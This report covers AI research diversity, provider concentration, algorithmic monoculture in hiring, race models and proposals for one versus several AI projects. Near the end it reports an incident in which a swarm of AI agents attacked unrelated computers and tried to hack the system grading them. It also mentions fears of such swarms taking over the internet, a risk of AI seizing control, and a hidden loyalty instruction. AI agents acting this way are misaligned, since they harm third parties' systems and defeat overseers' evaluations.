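| Diffusion language models | Drafts a whole passage and then refines it | Training text, chips and often the transformer itself |
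| World models | Learn how a scene or environment changes, often from video | Deep learning and its chips |
| Neurosymbolic systems | Add explicit rules or a program that checks proofs | A neural network that suggests answers |
| Bengio's non-agentic design | Aims to explain and predict, not to act | Deep learning and its chips |

By Stirling's measure, the first two would add little disparity, and Goel and colleagues' early results for Mamba, a state-space model, suggest the same. These two are also the easiest to pay for, because a company can adopt them without replacing its data, chips or staff. Neurosymbolic systems and world models would probably add more disparity. All five still depend on neural networks, so none would be a complete substitute if deep learning as a whole had a hidden defect.

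World models may be about to attract many more researchers. Khanbayov and Kurban found four signs in publication data that tend to appear before a topic surges, and world models showed them in 2025. The signs are only moderately reliable. In an earlier test, 27 per cent of the topics that showed them went on to surge, compared with 13.5 per cent of all topics.

### Why markets neglect what will be useful later

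These alternatives receive tiny sums compared with the billions of dollars a year that leading laboratories spend on mainstream models. Their prospects could explain the gap, but Daron Acemoglu showed in *Diversity and Technological Progress* (2011) that a market would underfund them even if everyone judged those prospects correctly.

His simplest example has two periods and one scientist. One technology is in use now, and an alternative may replace it in the second period. The scientist spends a share x of the available time on the current technology and the rest, 1 − x, on the alternative. The other symbols are:

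- h(x), the chance of improving a technology by spending x on it
- p, the chance that the alternative replaces the current technology in the second period
- v, the chance that someone else improves on the scientist's invention before the second period and takes the profits
- λ (lambda), the size of each improvement, so that 0.2 means 20 per cent better

The scientist does best by dividing the time so that a little more of it would be equally profitable on either technology. If h′ is the extra chance of success from a little more time, this happens when:

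h′(x) × [1 + (1 − p)(1 − v)] = h′(1 − x) × p(1 − v)

The 1 on the left is the profit from selling an improvement to the current technology straight away. The right side has no such term because nobody buys the alternative yet. A scientist who improves the alternative profits only if it comes into use before someone else overtakes that improvement.

A planner who cares about everyone's benefit also counts what later inventors build on the scientist's work:

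h′(x) × [1 + (1 − p)(1 − v) + (1 − p)v(1 + λ)] = h′(1 − x) × [p(1 − v) + pv(1 + λ)]

Suppose h(x) = √x, so that a quarter of the scientist's time gives a 50 per cent chance of success. Let p be 0.5, v be 0.8 and λ be 0.2. In the market, the bracket for the current technology is 1.1 and the term for the alternative is 0.1. Because h is a square root, the scientist's time is split in proportion to the squares of these values, so the alternative gets 0.1²/(1.1² + 0.1²) = 1/122 of it, or about 0.8 per cent. For the planner, the values are 1.58 and 0.58, and the alternative gets about 12 per cent.

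The gap comes entirely from v. When someone improves on the scientist's invention, the scientist loses the profit but society keeps the benefit. That loss discourages work on the current technology less, because the scientist has already sold the first improvement by then.

| Chance of replacement (p) | Chance of being overtaken (v) | Alternative's share in the market | Share under the planner | Extra value from the planner's choice |
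|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 10% | 10% | None |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8% | 12% | 4% |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 3% | 47% | 19% |

In the second row, the planner gives the alternative about 14 times as much effort, but this raises the expected value of the scientist's work by only about 4 per cent. The loss is serious only when the alternative is very likely to be needed. So the argument for funding other AI paradigms is much stronger for someone who expects deep learning to run into trouble than for someone who only thinks it might.

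Stronger patents would not easily solve the problem. Acemoglu points out that a system that rewarded inventors for everything later built on their work would make laser manufacturers pay royalties to Einstein. He suggests that a better remedy may be scientists who, rather than maximising profit, work on an unfashionable subject because they enjoy it or are unusually optimistic about it. The history of AI supports this, since a few researchers kept working on neural networks through decades when most of the field had given up on them.

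Such people also need someone to publish their work. Lu and colleagues simulated a rule, now common at AI conferences, that researchers who submit more papers must review more. The most prolific scientists came to dominate reviewing, and the accepted papers clustered around their tastes. The simulation had only 100 scientists and very simple assumptions, so it shows how a reasonable rule could narrow research but isn't evidence that this rule has done so.

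Samuel Kortum (2012), in *Comment on "Diversity and Technological Progress"*, accepted Acemoglu's main point but showed that it does not necessarily favour diversity. In Kortum's simplified version, inventors find it easier to make progress on the alternative, because fewer people have worked on it. The share of research that the market gives to the alternative is:

Share = [(ζ − 1)μ − r] / (ζδ)

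Here ζ (zeta) is how many times easier it is to make progress on the alternative, μ (mu) is the yearly rate at which alternatives replace current technologies, r is the interest rate and δ (delta) is the overall rate of invention. If ζ is 2, μ is 0.1, r is 0.03 and δ is 0.2, the market puts 17.5 per cent of research into the alternative. The planner would put all research there, because improvements to the current technology will become worthless when the alternative replaces it. So the market puts too little research into the alternative, as Acemoglu found, but its research is also more diverse than the planner's.

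Kortum also doubted that fear of being overtaken is the real reason people avoid alternative technologies. He thought that researchers attract one another because they learn from each other's work, and that electric cars had been slow to improve because too few good people were working on batteries. If the same is true of AI, a government that gave small grants to 20 neglected paradigms might see no progress in any of them, and would do better to fund two or three properly.

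### When it is better to converge

There is a good case for convergence. In 2017, recurrent networks had the users, the tools and the trained researchers, but the transformer displaced them within a few years because it worked better on the available machines. Deep learning itself had earlier overtaken far more popular methods. Lock-in in AI has so far been weak enough for a clearly better design to displace an established one, although chips and data centres cost far more now than they did then.

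*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that the field is stuck on a flawed design, and repeats LeCun's argument that language models' errors accumulate as their answers get longer. If each word had a 0.1 per cent chance of ruining an answer, only 37 per cent of 1,000-word answers would survive (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰), and almost no 10,000-word ones. But language models can notice and correct their own mistakes, and they now complete programming tasks that this argument would seem to rule out as too long. Critics of a dominant paradigm have to show that its flaws will last, and this flaw looks less permanent than it did a few years ago.

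The other argument for convergence is scale. In 2008 the economist Jeroen van den Bergh modeled the choice between scale and diversity as an investor dividing money between two technologies. Concentrating on one brings increasing returns, but investing in both creates a chance that someone will combine them into a third, as happened with AlphaGo. Van den Bergh and Paolo Zeppini later found that diversity becomes the better choice once the investor looks far enough ahead, and that the stronger the returns to scale, the further ahead the investor has to look.

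A simplified example with invented numbers illustrates how a short time horizon favours specialising in one technology. Suppose that a technology with a share x of the money produces x¹·² units of value a year. Putting everything into one technology then produces 1 unit a year, while splitting the money evenly between two produces 2 × 0.5¹·², or about 0.87. Suppose also that the even split brings a 2 per cent chance each year of discovering a way to combine the two technologies, which then adds 1 unit every year. Over ten years, the split loses more value than the discovery adds on average, but over 16 years or more the split is better. If returns to scale are stronger, with an exponent of 1.5 instead of 1.2, this takes 38 years. In either case, a company that must satisfy its investors within five years would specialise, even though the split would be better for a society that cares about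 its grandchildren.

If the chance of a discovery depends on the product of the two technologies' shares of the money, giving the second only a tenth lowers that chance to 0.72 per cent a year. The investor then has to wait 18 years to come out ahead instead of 16. This agrees with Kortum's suspicion that small programmes achieve little. It is also consistent with the earlier case for a modest reserve, because a reserve only has to work in an emergency, not produce new ideas.

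The strength of returns to scale in AI therefore matters, and the evidence on it is mixed. Tools, skills and chip designs are expensive to create and cheap to share, which favours concentration. But the benefit of making a training run bigger diminishes. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), a paper from OpenAI, found that a model's prediction error was roughly inversely proportional to computing power raised to the power 0.05. At that rate, a laboratory that trained with half the computing power would have an error only about 3.5 per cent higher. Small differences in error can matter a great deal to customers, so companies have reason to avoid even this increase. Governments and foundations are better placed to accept it because they do not have to sell the best model this year.

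### Whether AI will revive abandoned paradigms

AI now does some AI research, which could make neglected paradigms easier to develop. Much of the work that Mince and colleagues measured was tedious, such as rewriting functions to run on another chip, and coding agents are good at this. An AI could also read forgotten papers that no researcher has time for. But Acemoglu's model depends on scientists willing to work on unprofitable subjects, and an AI will work on whatever its owner chooses.

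*The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge* (2026) argues that AI could entrench existing methods. If people mostly use AI to get more out of these methods, the methods become more productive, and people lose more by giving them up. The AI may also be biased towards what is already popular. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) warns that research agents will favour well-known methods and highly cited papers, because these dominate their training text.

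There is little sign so far that language models have narrowed research in this way. Bekkerman and colleagues found that computer science papers were becoming more alike well before 2022, and that the trend had slowed slightly since 2021. But their data end in 2025, before AI was doing much research by itself, and would not show whether AI had revived any abandoned lines of research.

Faster research does not by itself make an alternative paradigm more attractive. Suppose an abandoned paradigm needs 200 years of one researcher's work to become useful, and AI makes every researcher ten times as productive. The paradigm now needs only 20 years of work, but the same 20 years spent on the dominant paradigm would also produce what used to take 200. A company choosing between the two has no more reason to pick the alternative than it had before. People whose dominant system has failed do have more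 reason to revive the alternative, because it now takes a tenth of the work and they have no better use for their time.

Chips limit how far this helps. Hooker reported in 2020 that a new generation of chips typically took two or three years to develop and cost $30 million to $80 million. AI may shorten the design work, but a factory still has to make the chips. A paradigm that runs on ordinary GPUs could be revived within weeks of someone wanting it, but one that needs its own hardware might take years.

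## What concentration among AI providers saves and risks

The chips that favour one paradigm over another also limit how many companies can be providers. Nvidia's chips supply more than 60 per cent of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world total at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, Google holds about a quarter of the computing power sold since 2022, and about three-quarters of its share comes from chips it designed. The other four companies rely mainly on Nvidia's chips.

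Most companies rent computing from a cloud provider instead of owning it. Haranas (2026), in *Cloud Market Share Q3*, reports that businesses spent $168 billion on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, for ordinary computing as well as AI. Amazon took 26 per cent of this, Microsoft 19 per cent and Google 16 per cent, or 61 per cent combined. Anthropic and SpaceX had entered the top ten for the first time that quarter. Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* puts the combined share of the three largest companies a year earlier at 63 per cent. The Herfindahl–Hirschman index, a measure of market concentration, is about 0.14 for the 2026 shares, the same as for seven companies of equal size.

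The market for frontier models is more contested. By late 2026 several American laboratories were overtaking one another within weeks, and the best Chinese open-weight models were some months behind. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five developers with the most AI computing power (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the laboratories inside Google and Meta) used less than half the world's supply at the end of 2025.

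That could change quickly. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic together have 20 per cent of the world's AI computing power, and their computing power quadruples each year while the world's total triples. Their share then grows by a third each year and passes 80 per cent within five years. Epoch AI offers this only as a naive illustration. Spending on AI chips and data centres was already approaching $1 trillion a year, so the growth may well slow before then.

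The laboratories are also less separate than their number suggests. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing power, and both rent from Amazon and Google. Anthropic has also agreed to rent a whole data centre from xAI, a direct competitor. A hospital that signed contracts with both OpenAI and Anthropic to protect itself against an outage might still have both models running in buildings owned by Amazon.

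AI applications can also be concentrated among a few vendors, even when many companies make the underlying models. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues note in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) that more than 60 per cent of the hundred largest American companies used screening software from one vendor, HireVue, in 2023.

### What scale saves

Training a model costs about the same whether a thousand people use it or a billion. Economic Policy's *AI monopolies*, a summary of a study by Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra, cites an estimate that Google spent $650 million training a Gemini model. If ten companies each trained a similar one, they would spend $6.5 billion, much of it on duplicated work.

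The saving per customer shrinks as the market grows. A second $650 million model would cost ten million users an extra $65 each, but a billion users only 65 cents each. Training costs have also grown, which keeps the saving from disappearing. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, or $50 for each of a billion users. Part of that pays for answering users' questions, though, and a rival would take over some of that work.

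A large provider can also afford specialists whom ten small ones would have to compete for. It can keep security staff on duty all night and fix a flaw for all its customers at once. If all providers use the same interface, a school can buy software without checking which model it works with. Common standards are easier to agree on when there are few providers, though they do not require a single one.

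Concentration may also save effort in oversight. Hedden and Raghavan suggest that discrimination may be easier to find and correct when one algorithm makes all the decisions. Bommasani and colleagues could examine 156 employers at once because all had used the same vendor, pymetrics, which screens applicants by how they play online games. Researchers from pymetrics had pooled the results for all jobs and found no racial gap large enough to prompt scrutiny under American guidelines. But when Bommasani and colleagues looked at each job separately, about 11 per cent of the jobs with enough data showed adverse impact against Black applicants, meaning that the software recommended them at less than four-fifths the rate of the most favoured group and the gap was statistically significant. A shared system makes an audit easier, but somebody outside the company still has to see the data and divide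 it up properly.

### What dependence costs

An outage at a shared supplier stops all its customers at the same time, including those who use it only through another company. A supplier that customers cannot easily leave can also raise its prices. The AI Now Institute, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, complains that cloud companies have automatically moved business customers to more expensive versions with new AI features. Prices can also rise for reasons other than market power. The price of renting AI chips rose by about 30 per cent in the first months of 2026, and Epoch AI thinks the most likely cause was heavy demand from OpenAI and Anthropic.

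Korinek and Vipra worry about regulatory capture, in which a company becomes so important that it can shape the rules meant to restrain it. This is a forecast, and it is harder to test than a claim about prices. Regulatory capture would matter more to later generations than high prices would, because those generations would inherit the rules.

A dominant provider's values also reach many people. Calvet-Bademunt, a free speech researcher, imagines Google's Gemini steering Gmail users towards messages that favour certain viewpoints, or refusing to help with others. Unlike a slanted newspaper, which people choose to read, an assistant built into an email program reaches everyone who writes email there.

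### How a better algorithm can leave everyone worse off

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that a monoculture can make decisions worse even in normal times. This weakens the usual justification for a monoculture, which is that everyone gets better decisions in normal times in exchange for some risk of a shared disaster.

Suppose two firms each hire one of three candidates, and only one candidate, Ann, is any good. The firms choose in random order. Each has a recruiter who recognises Ann half the time and otherwise ranks the three at random. A vendor offers an algorithm that recognises Ann 70 per cent of the time and otherwise ranks at random, but it gives every customer the same ranking. Before anyone knows which firm will go first, a firm's chance of hiring Ann is:

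| | Rival uses its recruiter | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its recruiter | 45.8% | 40.8% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 54.2% | 45% |

A firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both adopt it. Each then has a 45 per cent chance of hiring Ann, down from 45.8 per cent when both used recruiters. The shared algorithm ranks her last 10 per cent of the time, and then neither firm hires her. With two recruiters, she goes unhired only 8.3 per cent of the time, because the second may notice what the first missed.

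Kleinberg and Raghavan proved a more general version for two firms, under two conditions. The first is that when two equally accurate, independent rankings disagree about who is best, the first choice in either is better on average than its second choice. The second is that a firm hiring after another does better when the other firm used a less accurate ranking. If both conditions hold, then however accurate the recruiters are, there is some more accurate algorithm that both firms will choose, even though both would be better off using recruiters.

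The losses they calculated are small. In one case with three candidates, the total value of the people hired fell by about 4 per cent. With three firms and four candidates, each firm's average result fell from 0.552 to 0.551. The trap also disappears when the algorithm is accurate enough. In the example with Ann, the trap exists only if the algorithm recognises her between 60 and 75 per cent of the time. Above 75 per cent, both firms are better off sharing the algorithm than relying on their recruiters.

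Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, asked how bad such a trap could get with any number of firms and sources of advice. They proved that when every firm pursues its own interest, the total value of the people hired is at least half of the best possible total. In their proof, the guarantee holds if firms that choose earlier already hire people who make up half the value of the best possible arrangement. Otherwise, at least half the value is still available, and the firms could get that much on average by switching to the advice they would use in that arrangement. Since no firm wants to switch, they must already be doing at least that well.

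In Ann's case the best arrangement is for one firm to use the algorithm and the other to use its recruiter, which gets her hired 95 per cent of the time. If both firms use the algorithm, she is hired 90 per cent of the time, far above the guaranteed half. Kleinberg and colleagues call their result reassuring, but a guarantee of half still allows a very large loss. The guarantee also holds only if each source is more likely than not to rank any two candidates correctly. Without a limit on how biased the sources can be, there is no limit on the loss.

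### What a shared algorithm does to applicants

Sharing an algorithm hurts firms more when there are many of them, though some applicants gain. *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) models a large market in which applicants choose among the offers they receive. If each firm judges independently, an applicant gets a job when at least one firm scores them highly enough. Provided very large errors are rare, with enough firms almost everyone hired is among the best candidates, even if each firm judges poorly. Adding firms doesn't help in this way when they share an algorithm, because an applicant underrated by one firm is underrated by all of them.

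However, an applicant approved by the shared algorithm gets an offer from every firm and can take their favourite. If the firms judged independently, the same person might get only one offer, from their fifteenth choice. Sharing an algorithm therefore gives a strong candidate a better chance of the ideal job but a greater risk of no job. It also reduces the advantage of applying widely. This can favour poorer applicants, since students who sent 15 or more applications through a common American college admissions system were 2.5 times as likely to have attended a private high school.

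Peng and Garg assume that independent firms make unrelated mistakes, but language models' mistakes are related. Kim and colleagues simulated firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose independently, about 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interview (0.75²⁰). When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 per cent got none. This share rose only slightly when all the firms used models from the same company, so a market with several AI companies may already have most of the drawbacks of a market with one.

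Bommasani and colleagues looked for the same pattern in real decisions, using 4.2 million applications that pymetrics screened between 2018 and 2022. The software turned down about 42 per cent of applications on average, and employers usually rejected those people without looking further. Among people who applied for four jobs, it turned down 10 per cent every time, compared with roughly 3 per cent if the decisions had been independent. Among people who applied for ten, it turned down 4 per cent every time, when fewer than 2 in 10,000 would be expected at the average rate. Part of the reason is that pymetrics kept each person's game results for 330 days and reused them for every application.

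They compared this with an earlier experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. There, the pattern of rejections did match what independent decisions would produce. The comparison is less convincing than it looks because the researchers designed the invented applicants to be about equally appealing. Real applicants differ, and separate employers with good judgement would also tend to reject the same weak ones, so some of the excess is probably due to real differences between people.

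Bommasani and colleagues ran 939 applicants through 495 of the vendor's models, and even the least successful applicant would have passed 52 of them. But people usually apply for far fewer jobs than that. To bring the risk of rejection everywhere below 0.1 per cent, applicants would have needed to try 25 models related to the ones they had actually faced, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

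A shared component does not always have this effect. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) found that sharing training data reliably made systems fail the same people more often. Sharing a foundation model had mixed results, which depended on how developers adapted the model. So the companies in the earlier example that fine-tuned one open-weight model might still treat the same person differently, especially if each used its own data.

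### How a chip rule changes the number of suppliers

Governments can change the number of providers faster than markets do. A United States rule that came into force on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to companies based in China and other countries under an American arms embargo (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). American law already restricted sending such chips to China, but Chinese companies could rent them in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) gives national security as the reason for restricting these rentals.

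A Chinese laboratory that could no longer rent these chips would probably release new models less often. If it went from one release every six months to one a year, its newest model would be six months old on average instead of three. This delay would make the laboratory's models a weaker alternative to American ones, though it would not remove the laboratory from the market.

The rule could also affect suppliers outside China. It adds licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts many transactions with American companies there. A Brazilian firm that wanted to become a provider might therefore find it harder to get chips than an American competitor with a data centre in São Paulo.

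Over a longer period, restrictions may weaken Chinese model developers but add a second supplier of chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60%* reports that Chinese chip makers had 41 per cent of their home market for AI servers in 2025. Nvidia had 55 per cent, down from the 95 per cent it claimed before American sanctions. The Chinese government was also pressing data centres to buy domestic chips, so the sanctions do not explain the whole shift. If the shift continues, later generations may inherit fewer strong Chinese models from the 2020s but a second chip industry, which would be much harder to build from nothing.

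### Three remedies

Interoperability lets customers move their data and software from one provider to another. The largest customers can already do this. Anthropic uses chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon, and OpenAI has added Google and Amazon to its cloud suppliers. Switching is harder for smaller customers, which have fewer engineers, and Mince and colleagues' tests suggest that moving to different chips can take a lot of work. Making switching easier would reduce lock-in but not necessarily monoculture, since customers may all choose the same leading model. Sharing data can also spread a bad judgement, as it did when pymetrics reused one set of game results for many employers.

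Through public computing, a government buys computing power for universities and small companies. A $1 billion programme could match OpenAI's planned spending on computing for about a week, so it could not support a rival at the frontier for long. But it could fund 20 companies with as much money each as Inception, the start-up working on diffusion models for text, had raised. If the programme favoured the prestigious universities whose research Klinger and colleagues found so narrow, it might produce more of what companies already fund.

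Antitrust law can stop mergers and punish companies that exclude competitors. Korinek and Vipra want regulators to look especially hard at deals between AI developers and the companies that supply their chips, data or customers. If a provider becomes as essential as electricity, they would also bar it from choosing whom to serve. So far, courts seem to be slow. The United States sued Google over its search business in 2020 and won a ruling in 2024 that Google was an illegal monopolist, but the following year the judge declined to make the company sell its Chrome browser. During such a case, the leading AI product can change several times in a month.

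Breaking up an AI company would also do less for diversity than breaking up a railway. Both halves could keep a copy of the same model, so the two providers would start with identical products. Those products might diverge later, or each company might copy whatever made the other successful.

Competition authorities mostly ask whether customers today have a choice of supplier and a fair price. A market can meet both conditions and still leave later generations with only one kind of product. If three laboratories compete for the lead with similar language models, each has good reason to spend its money on the next language model, because it could lose its customers if it spent a year on something more unusual. A monopolist faces less of this pressure and can sometimes be more adventurous. AT&T's telephone monopoly paid for Bell Labs, where researchers invented the transistor. But a monopolist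 can also suppress an invention that threatens its main business.

Government purchasing might do more for later generations than another competitor building the same kind of AI. Canada sustained its heavy-water reactor design partly because it controlled a large customer for the reactors. A health service or tax office could likewise buy some of its AI from a supplier with a different design, accepting a somewhat worse product to keep that supplier's engineers employed.

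## The safety case for fewer AI developers, and the replies

A government that keeps a second AI supplier in business also keeps a second possible source of disaster. A hospital needs only one working system to get a diagnosis, so every extra developer makes the hospital safer. But extra developers add to the danger if a single careless one could release a model that helps somebody start a pandemic.

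If five developers each have a 2 per cent chance of failing, and their failures are independent, the chance that all five fail is 0.02⁵, or about 3 in a billion. The chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6 per cent. A hospital that needs only one of the five to work is therefore almost perfectly safe, but if any single failure could cause a pandemic, the risk of one is nearly five times what it would be with one developer.

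The first figure is far too low if all five developers share a flaw. If half of each developer's 2 per cent chance of failure comes from a fault in something they all use, such as a training dataset, they will all fail together about 1 per cent of the time, which is some three million times as often as if their failures were independent.

| How much of the risk the five share | All five fail | At least one fails |
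|---|---|---|
| None | 3 in a billion | 9.6% |
| Half | 1% | 5.9% |
| All | 2% | 2% |

The shared flaw also lowers the second figure, because failures that would have happened separately now happen together. The similarity between today's language models therefore makes extra developers less useful as backups but also less dangerous.

All this assumes that developers are equally careful however many there are. Merging the five companies would reduce the danger only if the merged project were less than about five times as likely to fail as each company had been. The argument also assumes that nobody can stop a failure once it starts. Dario Amodei (2026), whose company Anthropic sells AI, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that well-made AI is likely to be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly. If the other developers could contain four failures in five,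 the chance of at least one uncontained failure would be 1 − 0.996⁵, or about 2 per cent, the same as with a single developer whose failures nobody could contain. Containing that many seems plausible for computer worms but optimistic for pandemics.

### How a race makes developers careless

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how competition might affect caution. Each of n teams has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety level finishes first. Its AI then works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams and ranges from 0, when a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, when it regards a rival's success as no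 better than a disaster.

Suppose first that nobody knows how capable any team is, even their own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning in place of a rival is worth s × e. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and its AI is now more likely to fail by ε, which costs it ε/n. Teams stop cutting corners when the gain equals the cost:

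s = μ / (e × n), or 1 if this is greater than 1

With five teams, an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of 2, each team chooses a safety level of 0.8, so the chance of disaster is 20 per cent. With two teams, neither has any reason to compromise on safety.

The model gives higher risks when teams know more. These are the chances of disaster at an enmity of 0.5:

| What each team knows | μ | Two teams | Five teams |
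|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 2 | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own | 2 | 19% | 44% |
| Everybody's | 2 | 23% | 45% |
| Nobody's capability | 5 | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 5 | 3% | 1.3% |
| Everybody's | 5 | 10% | 22% |

A high μ means skill matters much more than cutting corners, so there is less to gain from taking risks. In the fifth row, more teams make the race safer. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks only if it is weak, and a weak team seldom wins against four others.

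AI companies today are probably closest to the case where every developer knows everybody's capability, because public benchmarks rank their models within days of release. In that case, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, so a lead of 0.1 and an enmity of 0.5 give a safety level of only 0.2.

Because e and n appear in the formula for s only as a product, halving the enmity between teams does as much good as halving their number. Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommend building trust and agreeing on common aims as well as merging teams. A merger could do harm if it made the remaining teams more hostile. With a μ of 1, the chance of disaster is 33 per cent for six teams with an enmity of 0.25, but 44 per cent for two rival blocs with an enmity of 0.9.

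Safety is only a handicap in this model, whereas real companies can sometimes gain from it. Amodei describes asking people who joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice to tell the companies they had turned down. Almost without fail, he writes, those companies became much more interested in the practice after hearing this from a few recruits. He is not a neutral source, and recruits can only reward practices they can see. But a monopoly would not face this pressure, because it would have no rivals to lose recruits to.

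### When the most optimistic developer decides

Extra developers can add danger even if none of them cares about winning. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg explained why in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). Suppose several well-meaning scientists could each publish the recipe for a dangerous virus, and each will do so if they think the benefits outweigh the harm. It takes only one of them to publish it, so the decision rests with whichever scientist is most overoptimistic.

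Suppose that releasing an AI model would do 1 unit of net harm, and that each developer's estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. A single developer will wrongly think the release beneficial 16 per cent of the time. If five developers judge independently, at least one will make this mistake 58 per cent of the time. If the five agree to follow a majority vote, they will wrongly approve the release 3 per cent of the time.

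Five developers who decide together do better than one who decides alone, so the unilateralist's curse is more a reason to pool decisions than to merge companies. Bostrom and his co-authors similarly suggested that people in this position discuss the matter, allow for their own likely error, or defer to the group. The voting rule matters, because if the release would actually do 1 unit of good, a majority would approve it 97 per cent of the time, but requiring all five to agree would block it 58 per cent of the time. Voting also helps less when the developers share mistaken beliefs, which seems likely among people who trained at the same universities and keep changing jobs between the same few companies.

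Bostrom made a broader argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compared inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but there may be a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He asked what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from common materials such as sand. His hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make devastation extremely likely, unless the world gets much better at policing individuals and at governing itself globally.

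If each powerful new AI model is a draw from the urn, more developers might mean more draws. But the number of draws depends on how much research is done, and a single project with all the chips might do as much research as many developers. The risk also depends on who gets access to a dangerous model. One developer that published the weights of such a model would make it available to more people than five developers that kept theirs secret.

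Bostrom's comparison of invention to drawing balls from an urn, one of which might be catastrophic, is a stronger objection to having several AI paradigms than to having several companies. A fifth language model much like the other four is unlikely to bring new kinds of dangers or benefits, but a new way of building AI might. Bostrom recognised that his remedies could also endanger later generations, because a state that could watch everyone closely enough to prevent a catastrophe could also make itself impossible to remove.

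### Proposals for a single project

People use the phrase "CERN for AI", after the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, for two different ideas. In 2017 the psychologist Gary Marcus wanted an international public laboratory working alongside private ones, which would add a developer. Others want a laboratory that replaces its rivals. In 2023 the investor Ian Hogarth described an "island", a secure government facility where researchers would build the riskiest systems. The same year, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a multinational consortium that would be the only body in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) considers how governments might build artificial general intelligence (AGI) together. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* includes a draft treaty in plain English.

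CERN has never been a monopoly. Fermilab, near Chicago, ran a competing collider until 2011. Within CERN, two large teams, ATLAS and CMS, built different detectors and analysed their data separately. Each team had found the Higgs boson independently when CERN announced the discovery in 2012. A single AI project could also set up two separate teams to keep some ability to check itself, although both would answer to the same management.

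Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) is the fullest comparison of one project with several. It accepts that merging Western projects would probably reduce racing between them, but perhaps not by much, since regulation could also reduce racing and teams inside one project might still compete.

A single project's effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooling Western chips could give the United States a longer lead, which would make it easier to slow down at a dangerous moment. But China might respond by pooling its own resources, or by trying to slow the American project, for example with a blockade of Taiwan. A single project might also be more bureaucratic and less inventive. And if politicians had justified it as a way to beat China, they would find it harder to pause, even with a large lead.

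Merging AI projects would also have mixed effects on security. A single project has fewer systems to defend and more money to defend them, but it is also a more tempting target, so spies may attack it sooner and harder. Forethought thinks merging would do more to protect model weights from minor thieves than from China, which has the resources to persist.

The two options differ most on power. A single project with no competitor would leave fewer outsiders with the expertise and motive to expose wrongdoing, such as a hidden instruction that made the AI loyal to one person. Outsiders would probably get less access to the best AI, because the project wouldn't need them as customers. The project would also work more closely with the government, leaving fewer independent centres of power. Rules could offset some of this, but the people in charge could later drop them, whereas a company can't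 choose to have no competitors.

Forethought tentatively concludes that merging would be harmful on balance, mainly because it would concentrate power and make a permanent dictatorship more likely. This conclusion depends partly on the probability that AI itself will seize control. The researchers put this below 10 per cent and say a higher estimate could change their minds. The conclusion also depends on the American government being willing and able to regulate several companies and protect them from spies, which looks like the weakest assumption. The researchers think the difference between a good and a bad version of either arrangement matters more than the number of projects.

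One proposed compromise is a central project that does only the initial training and safety tests, then shares its models with companies that fine-tune and sell them. This would spread commercial power and reduce the number of places where a dangerous model could first appear. But the companies' products would all share any flaw in the central model, and everyone who inherited that model would start from the values others had chosen for it.

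The reverse arrangement keeps the projects separate but requires them to get a central body's approval before training any significantly more capable model. That would deal with the unilateralist's curse without giving everyone the same AI.

### Separate companies, shared limits

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive proposed limits of this kind in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computers unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system grading them. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm might be able to take over much of the internet.

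His plan had three steps. Each leading company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so they could check its safety practices as well as its finished models. Companies in democracies would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. Finally, their governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, and OpenAI's chief executive promised to match it, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*. Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis also supported the idea, but according to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*, none of the three helped work out the details.

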